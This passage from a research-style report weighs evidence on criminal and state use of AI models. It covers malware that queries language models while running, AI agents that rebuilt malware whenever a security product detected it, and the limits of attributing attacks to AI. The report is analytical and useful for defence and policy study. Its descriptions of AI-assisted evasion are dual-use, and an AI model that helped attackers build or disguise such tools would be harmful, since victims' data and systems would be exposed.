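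This seriously limits comparisons between the study and the companies' reports, because many of the worst published cases involved such people, including GTG-20006 and the ShinyHunters affiliates. A few capable people can also do enormous damage without changing what is normal on a forum. Even if all the affiliates had described their attacks on a forum, they would have added only a few threads to nearly 100,000.

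#### Talk and practice

Hughes and colleagues found almost no discussion of agents that run criminal infrastructure, and no market for such agents. People with a profitable method may not want competitors to copy it, but the researchers argue that forum users gain status and customers by showing off what works. Earlier innovations in cybercrime also led people to sell related services and share guides.

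That is a good argument, but some of their own results weaken it. Discussion of AI-written articles peaked early and then declined, which they interpreted as a sign that the method had started to work well and people no longer needed to ask about it. A lack of discussion could therefore mean that a method works as well as that it has failed. And when forum users asked for bots that could browse online marketplaces, others told them to use ordinary commercial agents. The market for criminal tools may be smaller when a general-purpose agent can build them on request.

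Google has found more of a market than Hughes and colleagues did. In November 2025 it reported that the underground trade in AI tools had matured that year, and that several products supported different stages of an attack. But Google described what sellers advertised on English- and Russian-language forums, while Hughes and colleagues looked for signs that buyers had succeeded. Xanthorox, for example, was far from what its advertising described.

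Most of the disagreement probably arises because the studies cover different people. The forum study is better evidence about ordinary cybercriminals, and the companies' case studies about the most capable or ambitious ones. Anthropic's 832 banned accounts fit this explanation, because most of those users also wanted help with familiar preparatory work. The forum study is a good reason to doubt that AI has already turned large numbers of beginners into skilled hackers, but it is much weaker evidence about how dangerous a few dozen capable people have become.

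### Malware that uses a model while running

Most malware carries its instructions with it, but since 2025 security companies have found a few programs that send a request to a language model and act on the answer. The answer might be a command or a new piece of code. Because it can vary, these programs may be harder to detect with security software that looks for familiar code.

Google and the Slovak security company ESET have described four well-known examples. Only PROMPTSTEAL has confirmed use in a real attack.

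| Program | How it came to light | What the model does | Use against real victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Google identified it in June 2025 | Rewrites the program to disguise it | None known |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Google saw it in June 2025, and Ukrainian officials reported suspicious emails in July | Writes commands that collect files and system information | Yes, in Ukraine |
| HONESTCUE | Google observed samples in September 2025 | Writes code that downloads and runs more malware | None reported |
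| PROMPTSPY | ESET found samples on VirusTotal in February 2026 | Works out how to keep the malicious app open on a phone | Unconfirmed |

#### Two unfinished experiments

PROMPTFLUX was designed to request new versions of its own code from Gemini, and one variant was designed to do so every hour. But its developer had switched off the self-updating function in the samples Google examined, and the program couldn't compromise a victim's device or network. File names suggested the developer wanted to make money. Google disabled the associated accounts and other assets.

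The program HONESTCUE sent Gemini requests for code that looked harmless out of context. Google noticed that a single VirusTotal user had submitted many slightly different samples, perhaps to see whether antivirus products would catch them. Google concluded that one person or a small group was probably still testing the idea, and it couldn't connect the program to any known group.

#### A real attack on Ukrainian officials

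The PROMPTSTEAL malware is also known as LAMEHUG. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, found it after receiving reports on 10 July 2025 of emails impersonating ministry officials. The attackers sent the emails to people in government from compromised accounts. The malware posed as an image generator and, while the victim used it, queried a model for commands to collect documents and information about the computer.

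It used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba, through the hosting company Hugging Face. Alibaba would not have seen those requests, and outsiders discovered the misuse through its intended victims. The attackers were still partly observable because they relied on a hosting service instead of running the model themselves.

The program almost certainly used AI, because its code contains the requests. It is less certain who sent it. *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software*, a notice from the Ukrainian government's cybersecurity agency, SSSCIP, reports that CERT-UA had "moderate confidence" in a link to APT28, a Russian state hacking group. Google and MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026) both named APT28 without that qualification. Google may have had its own evidence, but MITRE's entry does not mention that CERT-UA was less sure.

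Google did not report how many computers PROMPTSTEAL infected or which documents it stole. The model's contribution seems modest, because it produced short commands for finding and copying files that a competent programmer could have written into the malware beforehand. Any advantage the model gave the attackers probably came from making the malware harder to recognise.

#### A phone app with uncertain victims

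PROMPTSPY gives its operator remote control of an Android phone and can capture the code that unlocks it. It uses Gemini only for the small job of locking an app in the list of recent apps. The steps vary between phones, so PROMPTSPY sends Gemini a description of the screen and follows its directions until the app is locked. This helps the malware work on many kinds of phone.

ESET had seen no infections among its customers and said PROMPTSPY might be only a proof of concept. But it found a website that had probably distributed the app and a fake bank page apparently aimed at people in Argentina, which suggest that somebody at least prepared to use it. Both sites were offline by the time ESET investigated.

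Google later found that PROMPTSPY's AI component could accept other goals, and presented the program as a sign of a shift towards autonomous attacks. Google's account describes what the developers may have planned, but ESET's is a better guide to what the program had been seen to do, which was to keep itself open.

Databases can record this sort of uncertain case as a harm. OECD's *Android Malware 'PromptSpy' Uses Google's Gemini AI for Persistence and Remote Access* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, states that the malware's use "leads directly to harm", but also calls it a proof of concept with limited evidence of deployment. A count of incidents in the database would therefore include PROMPTSPY, even though it may never have harmed anyone.

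#### Mistaking research for an attack

Experts can also misjudge who made a malware sample. In August 2025, ESET announced the discovery of PromptLock, which it described as the first AI-driven ransomware. According to NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*, researchers at the university had built it as a prototype, and ESET initially mistook it for an active threat. ESET had correctly worked out what the program did, but the file didn't show that academics had written it.

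These programs are weak evidence of how dangerous AI-assisted hacking is overall. Attackers don't need to put a model inside their malware to benefit from one, and in the most serious cases of 2026 they ran agents on their own side instead. Malware that depends on a commercial model also gives the model's provider a chance to cut off its access.

### How certain the use of AI is

A report of an "AI-powered attack" may be based on prompts that a company read or on a guess from the style of some code. In *FragBench*, Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues (2026) sorted 24 reported campaigns by how good the evidence of AI use was, because they needed realistic examples for a test of whether software can detect attacks split into harmless-looking requests.

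| Evidence that attackers used a model | Campaigns | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Directly observed, in a provider's records or in malware used in an attack | 13 | 54% |
| Inferred by a company, or seen only in malware with no known use | 5 | 21% |
| Unconfirmed | 6 | 25% |

Mehta and colleagues looked for campaigns that likely involved AI, but couldn't confirm its use in a quarter of those they found. The unconfirmed share would probably be higher in a collection of news stories about AI-assisted crime. Most of the campaigns were reported by large technology companies, including 14 by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which can examine their own models' records.

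The middle category combines doubt about whether the attackers used AI with doubt about whether they attacked anyone. The criminals in Google's zero-day case had a working exploit and a plan to use it, but Google inferred the role of AI from the code. PROMPTFLUX plainly called Gemini but had no known victims. Separate answers to the two questions would therefore be clearer.

Even the top category, which by definition includes PROMPTSTEAL, doesn't show how much AI helped.

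### Why victims can't easily tell

A company that investigates a break-in can find the commands the attacker ran, the files they left and the addresses they connected from. A command looks the same whether a person typed it, an ordinary script issued it or an AI agent chose it. High speed suggests automation, but attackers automated their work long before language models existed.

Investigators therefore look for traces of AI in the attackers' code. Google analysed CANFAIL, malware used against Ukrainian organisations, and found comments describing some blocks of code as unused filler. The attackers had probably asked a model for harmless-looking code to hide the malicious part. In another program, LONGSTREAM, Google found 32 separate checks for daylight saving time on the computer, none of which served the attack.

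Coding style is an uncertain guide to whether malware was written with a model, because some human programmers also write tidy code with lots of comments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that heavy commenting appears in 60% of malware written with a model and 10% of malware written without one. If half of all malware involved a model, about 86% of the heavily commented samples would too. If only a tenth did, 40% of those samples would. The strength of this clue therefore depends on how common AI use already is, which investigators are often trying to find out.

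Some traces of AI use point to a particular product, which makes them better evidence than neat formatting. Google linked COINBAIT, a set of fake cryptocurrency pages for stealing passwords, to the AI website builder Lovable partly because the pages loaded images from Lovable's service.

Scam victims have even less to examine. A fluent message might come from a model, a hired translator or a native speaker. As more people use AI for ordinary writing and programming, investigators will also learn less from discovering that a criminal used it. They will already be able to assume some use, and the discovery won't show whether the model made a difference to the crime.

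### Cases that outside evidence supports

#### Spies on hotel Wi-Fi

The best-supported case is GTG-20006, the Russian espionage actor that attacked companies running hotel Wi-Fi. The security firm ReliaQuest described parts of the campaign on 23 July 2026, followed by Microsoft on 31 July and Anthropic in September.

*Attack via Hotel Wi-Fi Targets Microsoft 365 Account Credentials* (2026), a summary by Thailand's cybersecurity response team, ThaiCERT, described attacks in several American cities and parts of India and Saudi Arabia. The attackers redirected hotel guests to fake Microsoft login pages. Microsoft (2026) found compromised Wi-Fi networks in several countries and traced the attacks to a part of Midnight Blizzard, which the US and British governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

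Microsoft's evidence came from networks and malware, and it fits Anthropic's account in some detail:

- Microsoft did not know how the attackers had got into the networks, but suspected that they had access to services shared by many venues. Anthropic found that the actor had broken into at least three companies that supply hotel Wi-Fi.
- Microsoft saw the attackers changing their malware rapidly, and found comments in the code about avoiding particular Microsoft detections. Anthropic saw AI agents rebuild malware whenever a security product detected it.
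- Anthropic listed a program called CloudSyncSvc among the actor's malware. Microsoft found malware that disguised itself as a "Cloud Sync Service".

These matches make it very unlikely that Anthropic invented or misunderstood the hotel attacks. The evidence that the attackers used AI is less independent. Microsoft wrote that AI had supported "a significant portion" of the operations, but it may have learned about some of the AI use from Anthropic and OpenAI, which it thanked for helping with the investigation. From the code alone, Microsoft said only that whoever wrote one program "might have leveraged" AI.

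The attribution isn't fully independent either. Anthropic said its attribution was consistent with public reporting, which may include Microsoft's report. The companies' agreement is therefore weaker evidence about who was responsible than about what happened to the hotels.

#### A tip about propaganda

The tip from All Eyes on Wagner about the operation in the Central African Republic was valuable because Anthropic's classifiers had no part in selecting the case.

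Journalists and researchers can also learn about money and people that an AI company never sees. Forbidden Stories and its partners studied 76 internal documents, totaling 1,431 pages, from a Russian influence network that called itself "the Company". An anonymous source had sent them to the editor of The Continent, an African newspaper. IStories' *The Central African Republic Supports Trump* (2026) reported that several newsrooms and research groups had confirmed that the documents were authentic. The documents recorded almost 660 million rubles (about $8.6 million) of spending in ten months, including payments to African media to cover a pro-Trump rally in the Central African Republic.

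All Eyes On Wagner (2026) separately described a propaganda system there that combined local networks with extreme violence. This supports the wider picture of organised Russian influence work in the country, but it doesn't confirm what the radio operator used Claude for. The leaked documents cover only January to November 2024, before the activity in Anthropic's report. They show that such networks pay for coverage and events as well as text, which is consistent with distributing propaganda being a bigger obstacle than writing it.

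#### Matching requests to attacks

Google can sometimes make this kind of check itself because it investigates attacks as well as running a model. An actor it calls UNC6418 used Gemini to look for specific people's email addresses and login details. Soon afterwards, Google saw the same actor send phishing messages to all of those accounts, in a campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. The phishing messages are much better evidence of harm than the prompts alone, though the actor might have found the addresses without Gemini.

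The match is often weaker. A Chinese group, Temp.HEX, used Gemini and other AI tools to research people in Pakistan. Google did not see it attack those people, but later saw it pursue similar targets there. Google also reported in February and May 2026 that it had not found the content influence operators made with Gemini anywhere in public. The operators may never have published it, or Google may have failed to recognise it.

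### What nobody outside has checked

Outside evidence is much better at confirming that an attack happened than at showing how much of the work AI did. This is why the dispute over GTG-1002 remains unsettled. Anthropic's claim that agents did nearly all the work in one ShinyHunters affiliate's 34-hour theft also rests on its own records. The affected companies could confirm that someone stole their login tokens, but would have little way of knowing whether a person or an AI had planned each step.

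An independent investigator could check such a claim by comparing the provider's full record of a case with the victim's logs. The times of the model's commands should match the activity on the victim's network, and the record would show when people intervened. Companies can work together on a live case, as Microsoft did with Anthropic and OpenAI, but neither Microsoft's nor Anthropic's published account of the hotel attacks includes such a comparison.

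There is also little outside evidence about private criminal groups. Researchers can't easily join them, and members who do talk have reasons to exaggerate. Police sometimes seize criminals' computers, which could show what they asked a model to do and what they did with the answers. Such records would be especially useful when criminals run open-weight models privately, because no provider holds a copy. Without them, a break-in that shows no trace of AI could be the work of someone who never used it or someone who used it carefully.
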